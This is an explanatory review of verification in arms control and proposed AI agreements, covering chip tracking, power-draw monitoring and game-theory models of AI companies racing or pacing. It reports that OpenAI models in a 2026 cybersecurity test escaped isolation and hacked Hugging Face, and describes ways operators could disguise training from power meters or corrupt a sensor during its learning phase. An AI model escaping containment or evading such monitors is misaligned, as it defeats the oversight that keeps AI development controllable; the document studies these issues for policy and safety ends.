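Coe and Vaynman test the theory on negotiations over Iraq's weapons, arms talks between the world wars, and the Cold War. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that concealed the programmes and protected him. He had reason to fear the inspectors, because the CIA had penetrated their teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

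The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspectors because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, since a country could quickly call up reservists and convert civilian aircraft factories to military use. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

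Cold War negotiations to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964. Similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count silos from space. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

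These paired negotiations are the best evidence for the theory, because in each pair the same two governments discussed similar limits. But other things also changed. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, and by 1987 it had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Coe and Vaynman also chose their cases for variety instead of sampling all negotiations. The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes them important but does not show how often the trade-off prevented a deal.

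Some critics think there is a more basic obstacle than monitoring. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to upset it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, says we should ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they could verify a deal. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. This only partly answers Trachtenberg, because a state may expect to gain more from an open arms race than any rival would concede in a deal.

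The severity of the trade-off also depends on what leaders believe they must hide. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that these beliefs can change. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders decided that their generals' secrecy protected waste and incompetence more than military strength, and dropped their objection to inspections. This dependence on beliefs makes the theory hard to test, because a government that opposes an agreement for other reasons can always cite the risk of spying.

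Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* argues that states take that risk when political upheaval in a rival makes the rival's intentions less certain. A state that had expected only cheating now sees some chance of cooperation, and accepts intrusive inspection to guard against being wrong. The book counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, many with little or no monitoring.

### Disputes over what the findings mean

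Coe and Vaynman assume that inspectors never report cheating that did not happen, and say that a modest number of false alarms would not change their results much. With real instruments, governments also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963, when seismometers could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty was tolerable, rather than technical calculations.

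Ambiguous findings can also keep a dispute going for years. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran that it visited in 2019 and 2020, and spent years asking Iran to explain them. It eventually linked them to an undeclared nuclear programme that had run until the early 2000s, so they were little evidence of what Iran was doing at the time of the visits. On 12 June 2025 the agency's governing board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Israel had other reasons, above all Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. In a September 2025 statement, the agency's director general said the June attacks on nuclear sites had brought inspections to a complete halt.

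A treaty can survive a dispute over a violation. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began building a radar that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and it did not settle the matter until 1989. In the meantime, the Soviet Union and the United States stayed in that treaty and concluded another on intermediate-range missiles. Egel and Vaynman point out that the 1972 treaty had a joint commission to work through compliance questions, and that the Iran nuclear deal allowed for sanctions that would end if Iran reversed its violations.

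### How scientists caught a banned gas

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. All members were supposed to have stopped making one of them, CFC-11, which was common in insulating foam, by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that since 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast as before. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production. The measurements suggested that the increase came from East Asia.

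A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest because the network picks up little air from many other parts of the world. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. China inspected the industry and closed illegal producers. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise, and emissions from eastern China also fell sharply.

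The breach took five or six years to expose. In the earlier example of slow responses, cooperation barely survives a five-year delay and fails at six. The protocol survived because its members' payoffs do not resemble a prisoner's dilemma. Substitutes for CFC-11 are available and affordable, so a government gains little by allowing production. The violators were private firms that saved money by breaking Chinese law, and no other country would have gained by making CFC-11 in retaliation. Enforcement depended on the Chinese government finding and stopping the firms, and the published measurements put pressure on it to do so.

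The detection method also exposed no secrets, because the stations were outside China. The damage was limited, because a few years of extra emissions only slightly delay the ozone layer's recovery. An agreement on AI would have fewer of these advantages, because air sampling from abroad cannot detect a secret training run, and the lead from such a run could last.

### What inspectors could check in AI

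*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared uses of AI chips are accurate and follow the rules, and they must rule out undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres. Someone who wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so the whole system detects cheating about as well as its weakest check does. The table compares the main methods.

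| Method | What it shows | What it misses | What a rival learns | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | How many chips are where | Hidden sites, and what the chips are doing | Location and size of computing capacity | Inspectors could start now; remote checks need more secure chips |
| Measuring power use | Whether a site is probably training a model | Hidden sites, and what the model can do | When and how heavily a site is working | Laboratory tests and simulations |
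| Checking training records | Whether a declared run happened as described | Undeclared runs | Models, code and data, unless trusted computers do the checking | Research stage |
| Guarantees built into hardware | What each chip has run | Chips without the feature, or with a hidden flaw | Little, if the hardware is secure | Basic features exist, but not secure enough against a state |
| On-site staff, interviews and whistleblowers | Suspicious conduct of any kind | Schemes among a few loyal people | Whatever the staff see and hear | Available now |

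Hidden sites are the hardest problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that inspectors could reliably find secret data centres, partly because many small sites can train one model together. They would track the chips instead, starting at the few factories that make them. Inspectors would count existing chips and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. A chip's response time to distant servers could also show roughly where it is, but anyone who extracted its secret key could fake the response. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses such location checks as a way to enforce American export controls, which face large-scale smuggling. Some proposals do not cover hidden sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, would record the data passing between a data centre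 and the outside world, but does not address undeclared chips.

Among monitoring methods, power measurement has advanced furthest in theory. Training alternates between heavy computation and lighter communication about once a second, a rhythm that a meter can detect. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter for a whole facility. When the operator did not try to hide training, the meter detected at least 96 per cent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

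In small-scale tests, the disguise also required the operator to use 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model. A meter can therefore deter cheating by making it less rewarding as well as by exposing it. In the running example, if the extra computing lowered T from 3.2 to 2.8, the detection rate needed at δ = 0.5 would fall from 47 to 20 per cent.

These results come from simulated data centres, and the meter detects a rhythm that some other kinds of work share. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took measurements from real hardware, using a sensor on the current supply of a graphics processor, the type of chip used for AI. The system learned to recognise permitted work and then detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among it, typically within three seconds. But if an operator secretly trained a model during the learning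 phase, the system could learn to classify training as normal, and no alarm would reveal the mistake. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) instead uses physical limits to calculate the maximum amount of hidden computing consistent with a power reading, and tests the method on Nvidia's A100 chips.

Inspectors could get more precise answers from training records. A company would declare its code, data and intermediate versions of a model, and inspectors would rerun random parts of the training to see whether they got the same result. They would then check that the declared work accounts for all the site's computing time. Both sides would have to trust the computers used for the reruns, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors would also need to recognise code and data made to fool the test.

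Hardware-based guarantees would let chips produce such evidence themselves. Some AI chips already have a protected area that can run an approved test on a model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the model's owner. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an earlier judgement that checking a chip's work in detail still required access to the customer's code or data, but adds that the technology is getting closer to working without that access. Protection against tampering by a determined government is further off. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* says the tamper-resistant monitoring that such checks rely on does not yet exist.

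Rival states would also have to trust how the chips are made. In *Part III* of a series on these guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that each bloc keep a representative at the factories and that inspectors extensively test a random sample of the finished devices, for example one in a thousand. If a state slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, this sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. If it slipped in 100, the chance would be under 10 per cent, even though a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

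Cost could be a bigger concern here than in nuclear inspections. If the guarantees added 5 per cent to the price of a chip, a figure Aarne and Petrie use for illustration, they would cost $5 billion for every $100 billion of chips. That is about thirty times what the IAEA spends on safeguards in a year.

Monitoring that relies on people needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the most readily available methods, and outside evaluators already work inside some AI companies. A large project involves many people who might disclose a violation. How well such monitoring works depends on how many of them know about the violation and how loyal they are, so it will probably work worst where a government can punish anyone who speaks to inspectors.

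### Secrets and false alarms in AI monitoring

Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all large training runs. A single data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors who check its chips and network traffic could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organises training. Progress in AI adds to the risk, because a rival can store reports that look harmless now and analyse them later with more capable systems.

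Daley fears a vicious circle in which a government that worries about spying restricts access, and critics on the other side cite the remaining doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the worry about spying. The proposed remedy is monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party see what the systems collected. Daley concedes that nobody has shown this can work against a state. Daley also wants joint technical tests to begin before negotiators take fixed positions, as happened over two decades of work on detecting nuclear tests. Researchers from the two countries are already studying the problem together in Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026).

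Even very accurate sensors would produce false alarms, because there are so many sites and chips to watch. If 100 data centres each had a meter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a day, the meters would wrongly flag a compliant operator about every ten days. Kimpson's chip-level sensor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate sensors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

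If the parties to an agreement responded to each of these alarms with a period of racing, they would be racing most of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of milder responses, beginning with a request for clarification. If doubts remain, the inspectors would investigate, then use more intrusive checks on the suspect site, and only later demand a temporary halt to its work or impose a partial penalty. This filters out false alarms while exposing few secrets, because most sites never face the intrusive checks. However, a real cheater can keep training while these steps are carried out.

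## When competing AI companies race and when they hold back

The running example gave each party two choices, to hold back or to race, with fixed payoffs. AI companies can also choose any speed in between, and racing becomes more dangerous once their models advance beyond what safety methods can handle. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes both features in a model of two companies that care only about profit. In this model, the companies can slow down without a government forcing them to, but only if the danger is large enough and each can soon see what the other is doing.

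### Speed, safety and a shared disaster

Each company chooses a speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (the fastest possible) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so one unit of capability is a year's work at full speed. The safety level is the most capability that existing safety research and institutions can handle. It rises by g a year, where g is between 0 and 1. The companies cannot change this rate.

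A disaster cannot occur while the more capable company stays at or below the safety level. If that company exceeds it, a disaster may occur and permanently end both companies' profits, whichever company caused it. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disasters arrive. A hazard of 0.2 a year means about an 18 per cent chance of disaster within a year.

A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow if they advance at the same pace.

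In this model, a company that races develops at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, companies that are tied race until they reach the safety level, then advance at exactly the rate g. If they are moderately above the safety level, they pause until safety catches up. If one company has fallen behind, it races until it draws even, while the leader does whatever benefits it most, which may mean waiting.

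### How dangerous racing must be

Take two companies that are level with each other and with safety. If they pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) and there is no risk. With a discount rate of r, each unit of current profit is then worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If they race, profits grow at the full rate α − β, but the hazard works like extra discounting:

R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the second denominator is at least as large as the first, which simplifies to

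**λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)**

The left side is the danger the companies avoid by slowing down together, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. If the hazard rises as they race, λ is the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

Suppose r = 0.25 (a yearly δ of about 0.78), α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.5. The cutoff is then 0.1. Pacing is worth 6.67, while racing at a hazard of 0.2 is worth 4.

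A hazard rate of 0.1 is alarming because it means a chance of nearly 10 per cent a year that the whole industry's profits end for good. If racing together doubled profits every year, the cutoff would rise to about 0.35, or a 29 per cent chance a year. (The discount rate would also have to be higher to keep the sums finite.) Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that also cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down at lower hazards.

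The cutoff shows which outcome the companies prefer, but it does not settle which one they reach. The paper finds three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and companies that start level at the safety boundary cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

These results cover strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety, not on past actions. A company that speeds up gains no lead because its rival sees this at once and races too, so the lower boundary matches the comparison of payoffs. The upper boundary comes from the case of a leader whose rival will race regardless. If this leader slows to g for a while, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard. It gives up more than it would in a joint slowdown because its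 rival keeps advancing.

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the two cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.25. At a hazard of 0.2, both companies would prefer pacing, but they can remain stuck in a race. If α were 0.3 and β were 0.1, the upper cutoff would be 0.15, and racing would not be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.2. The more a rival's progress hurts, the wider the range of hazards in which companies can get stuck. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to describe this situation in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he replied, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes the remark.

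*Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that two companies can sometimes both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, if they can base their behaviour on what has happened before. The example with a hazard of 0.2 meets the conditions for this. Even companies that cooperate well may therefore choose to run some risk of disaster.

### Which shocks lead back to racing

The next table applies the model to the example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. The two middle columns measure capability in years of full-speed work. "Overshoot" is how far above the safety boundary two equally capable companies can be and still pause. "Lead" is the largest advantage that a leader at the safety boundary will let its rival close. The last column gives the longest time companies can hide their progress without making pacing unsustainable.

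| Hazard | Value of racing | Equilibria | Overshoot | Lead | Hidden for (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.00 | Racing | – | – | – |
| 0.12 | 5.88 | Both | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 5.00 | Both | 0.64 | 1.16 | 2.36 |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | Both | 1.02 | 2.68 | 5.88 |
| 0.30 | 2.86 | Pacing | 1.40 | Any | Any |

News that AI is more dangerous than the companies thought favours pacing. A rise in the hazard from 0.05 to 0.12 makes pacing possible, but companies already racing will continue unless each expects the other to slow down. Reassuring news can do more immediate harm, because a fall from 0.12 to 0.05 makes permanent pacing impossible.

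Bad news about safety research can make companies race, the opposite of the effect of bad news about AI itself. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 and two companies believe they are half a year's work above the safety level. They pause for a year while safety catches up. If they then learn that their safety methods do not work and that they are 1.5 years' work above the safety level, they would need to pause for three years. They race on instead, because their existing models would remain dangerous throughout the pause.

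Faster safety progress favours pacing because companies give up less growth by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.10. A hazard of 0.12 is then above both, leaving only pacing. If g instead falls to 0.2, the cutoffs rise to 0.16 and 0.40, and the same hazard is below both, leaving only racing.

The result changes when safety research makes models above the safety level less dangerous without raising that level. If this cuts the hazard from 0.15 to 0.09, racing becomes worth 7.14, more than the 6.67 from pacing. Companies that had faced no risk now accept a 9 per cent chance of disaster each year. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) describe a similar effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of two states that decide when to deploy a risky technology and how dangerous a version to use. A safety improvement can lead them to deploy a more dangerous version, so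 that total risk rises. Beyond some point, further improvements reduce the risk.

A large capability gap makes the leader less willing to wait for its rival. At a hazard of 0.12, the leader lets its rival catch up if its lead is under about five months of full-speed work, and otherwise races to keep the lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower is harmless because only the more capable company's position creates danger. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a follower can also cause a disaster. It cuts corners to win if it is hostile enough to the leader and close enough behind to have a reasonable chance, but not otherwise. The risk falls once it catches up.

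Impatience does not affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, but it matters when the hazard builds up gradually. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.0225 with each year of racing. At a discount rate of 0.25, the effective hazard is 0.103, just high enough for pacing. At a discount rate of 0.45, it is 0.062, because impatient companies give less weight to the later, more dangerous years, and racing is the only outcome left.

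### Hidden models

AI companies often use models internally before they release them. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model becomes visible to the rival, earns money and creates danger only after a fixed delay of L years. Each company follows a grim trigger strategy, holding back until the other's releases show that it has raced, then racing forever. By the time a company's releases reveal that it has been racing secretly, it has a lead of (1 − g)L, and its rival can match its speed but cannot erase the lead.

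With a hazard of 0.12, the companies can sustain pacing if the delay is at most about 11 months. No delay is short enough when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, while any delay is tolerable above the upper cutoff because even a company acting alone would rather stay safe. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten or remove the delay.

The assumption that a hidden model has no effect until its release is doubtful. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) note in *AI Safety and Competition* that a company with better internal models can also develop the next model faster. A hidden lead could therefore grow during the delay, and companies would need to detect it sooner than the table suggests. Internal models can also cause accidents before release, which would make secret racing less attractive to a company that understood the risk.

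### Can knowing more make a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), an older and influential model, seems to show that companies are safer when they know less about each other. It models several teams that each choose once how much safety to give up for speed. Safety runs from 0 to 1, and a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score always wins, and it then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety.

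Capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, so a higher μ makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The next table shows the percentage risk of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, for four cases at three levels of knowledge.

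| Teams | e | μ | Know no capabilities | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

When the teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the second team. In a close race, the leader has to give up nearly all its safety to stay in front. When each team knows just its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. But public knowledge of capabilities reduces the risk in the third row, where enmity and μ are both low.

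In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race between two states in which the higher score does not always win. A parameter, m, measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. In their main illustration, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. When luck matters more, cutting corners on safety improves a state's chance of winning by less, and states that know they are far apart in capability compete less.

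Where openness does cause harm, the harm may also be small. As m grows without limit, their model approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. The older paper's formulas, with μ and e from their illustration, give a risk of about 49 per cent with either kind of knowledge.

Two Cold War examples suggest that information about a rival's progress might slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000. Earlier knowledge of the real numbers might have slowed that race. In 1957, the public launch of the first Sputnik satellite showed that the two countries were close competitors, and the United States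 sped up its own programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are not a test of it.

These models disagree with *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mainly because each side in them chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the other's choice. If companies learn that they are close, both have more reason to cut corners. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the companies keep choosing, so each can learn whether the other has sped up while there is still time to respond. Openness is therefore most useful when companies already have an agreement, and can do harm when they do not. Monitors of an agreement could reduce the harm if they reported whether each company is keeping to its agreed speed but did not publish a ranking. They could not hide the ranking completely, because a leader that is waiting for its rival needs to know when the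 rival has caught up.

Faster information can hurt companies that don't trust each other, even if they can respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* shows this in a model in which stopping is permanent, each company learns of its rival's stop after a random delay, and each suspects that the other might never stop. They can coordinate by both stopping on an agreed date, or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows. Faster detection helps the company that stops first, because a rational rival follows it sooner. But it undermines the agreed date, because each company loses little if it keeps racing until it has proof that the other has stopped.

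In one of the paper's examples, each company puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 per cent. Even this little trust can be enough for both to stop, because each period of racing carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster. If detection takes more than about 2.3 periods on average, both can stop on an agreed date, although racing forever is also an equilibrium. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If it takes less than 0.56 periods, a company gains by stopping first whenever its rival is too likely to hold out, which limits the chance that two rational companies race forever. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore be worse than no improvement, while a large one helps.

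### More than two companies

Most of these results are for two companies, and the AI industry has more. In the *Racing to the Precipice* table, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 per cent when all teams have full information. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

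Their model also has a critical number of companies. A company can expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer companies than this, but when there are more, each expects AGI to do more harm than good and races anyway. Extra resources for each company always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the danger reverses at the critical number. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can improve safety when there are few companies, because each can then invest in both speed and safety. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few companies. The researchers also find that a company can lead its rivals to slow down by convincingly committing to move slowly itself.

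Fewer companies would make coordination easier, but critics of pacing worry that pacing would protect the leading companies from competition. A simple extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests they have a point. With three companies, if each one's progress still reduced the others' profits at a rate of 0.3, racing together would change each company's profits at a rate of 0.5 − (2 × 0.3) = −0.1 a year. All three would then gain from slowing down even if AI were harmless, as members of a cartel gain from restricting output, so regulators could not take the companies' enthusiasm for pacing as proof that the companies think AI is dangerous.

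### Doubts about the disaster

The risk of a shared disaster does not always discourage racing. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, asks why the United States and China are accelerating when standard investment theory predicts that extreme uncertainty will make them wait. In Tan's model, a catastrophe that would hit both sides equally does not affect either side's decision about when to move. Wioletta Dziuda similarly argues that companies might race towards AGI even when they expect it to do more harm than good, because they would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part and so may as well try to win. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, fear of the disaster restrains a company because slowing down can lead its rival to slow down as well. A company that does not expect its rival to respond this way has much less reason to hold back.

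The companies in that model also agree on how large the hazard is. If instead one company in the example believes the hazard is 0.2 and the other believes it is 0.05, the second values racing at 10 and pacing at 6.67, so it races. The least worried company can therefore prevent an agreement that all the others want.

Uncertainty about the danger can also make companies too cautious. In the model of Choi and colleagues, two companies choose whether to deploy a possibly unsafe technology now or test it and decide later. If one deploys, both learn whether it is safe. When the risk that it is unsafe is fairly low, the advantage of being first can push both to deploy too early. When the risk is higher, each may wait for the other to deploy first, even though they would earn more in total if both deployed. But the model assumes that companies can withdraw an unsafe technology and carry on, so it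 does not apply to a disaster that ends the industry.

Some dangers might also remain after companies stop. *Racing to Ruin* considers a permanent risk that depends on the most advanced technology anyone has built. A company then stops only when the growth in profit from further development is no more than λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the existing hazard and λ′ is the rate at which development adds to it. If r and λ′ are both 0.1, a company facing a hazard of 0.1 stops once profit growth falls to 0.5, while one facing a hazard of 0.4 continues until it falls to 0.2. Companies that already face severe danger have less future profit to protect, so a shock that raises the permanent risk can prolong the race.

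## How AI companies' promises of restraint have held

In a model, a company either holds back or races. Real companies publish policies, sign open letters and answer each other on social media, so it can be hard to tell what they have bound themselves to do. Their promises of restraint fall into four kinds:

- An unconditional promise binds a company whatever its rivals do.
- A conditional promise binds it only while its rivals behave comparably.
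- In a joint agreement, several companies accept the same terms, each in return for the others' acceptance.
- Public support is a statement that restraint would be good, without a promise to practise it.

The running example shows why a company might avoid unconditional promises. At δ = 0.5, a party that cooperates with a cooperating rival gets 5.0 over the whole game. If the rival has promised restraint unconditionally and keeps its word, the party can get 6.4 by racing forever. If the rival's promise is conditional, so that it stops holding back once it has been cheated, racing yields only 4.2 and the party does better by cooperating. If the shared danger reduced T to 2.0, however, racing forever would yield 4.0, and nobody would gain by exploiting an unconditional promise.

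### Clauses about rivals

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required for models that have them. Some frameworks let the company apply weaker safeguards if its competitors do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 is less specific. It says that Google's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones, because some measures do very little to protect society unless everyone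 adopts them.

These clauses resemble trigger strategies. They let a company promise more in the first place, because it doesn't have to fear being the only careful one. But a trigger strategy deters cheating because cheaters know what will follow, and a company that says it "may" relax its safeguards has made no threat. The clauses also do little to deter a developer that trails the leaders and is not worried about a disaster.

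Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones can spread one company's defection to the rest. If each of a company's five rivals has an independent 10 per cent chance of such a release in any year, the chance of at least one is 41 per cent. If all the other companies have similar clauses, that one release lets them all relax. The company that would benefit from relaxing also judges whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, which makes false alarms more likely. OpenAI's clause limits the damage by requiring it to stay more careful than the rival, so it could not relax as far as the defector had. Without that condition, these clauses seem more likely to spread a defection than to prevent one.

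Anthropic's promise of restraint was nearly unconditional at first but is now conditional. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it not to train or release models above certain capability levels until it had the matching safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic would now delay development mainly if it was ahead of its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It is least likely to be clearly ahead in a close race, when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

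OpenAI's framework has also changed since 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it.

### The summer of 2026

The July statement Pacing the Frontier asks the US government to help develop tools for slowing down but commits nobody to use them, so it is public support rather than a promise. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In a stag hunt, such knowledge can help even without a promise, because each hunter's main fear is that the other does not want the stag.

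In the same month, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This shock raised support for restraint, much as the Cuban missile crisis had, by making unrestrained competition look worse to several rivals at once. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down, along with AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

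OpenAI slowed down first. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. The company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Axios reported at the time that the pause applied to some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and would last two weeks.

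The pause delayed Astra's release only briefly. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said it would need stronger safeguards. Astra was on sale by 11 September. The release was consistent with a framework that calls for better protection, rather than a halt, at higher levels of danger.

OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to pause, although it was already considering a joint pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with others. Siddiqui also reported that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company with such a shortage gives up less by training fewer models,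 so any slowdown in September is weaker evidence of OpenAI's willingness to make sacrifices.

### Three steps and three replies

On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps towards pacing, which he said did not mean halting training. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this unconditionally. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. In the third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

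The heads of three rival companies responded within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" without saying which parts he meant. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

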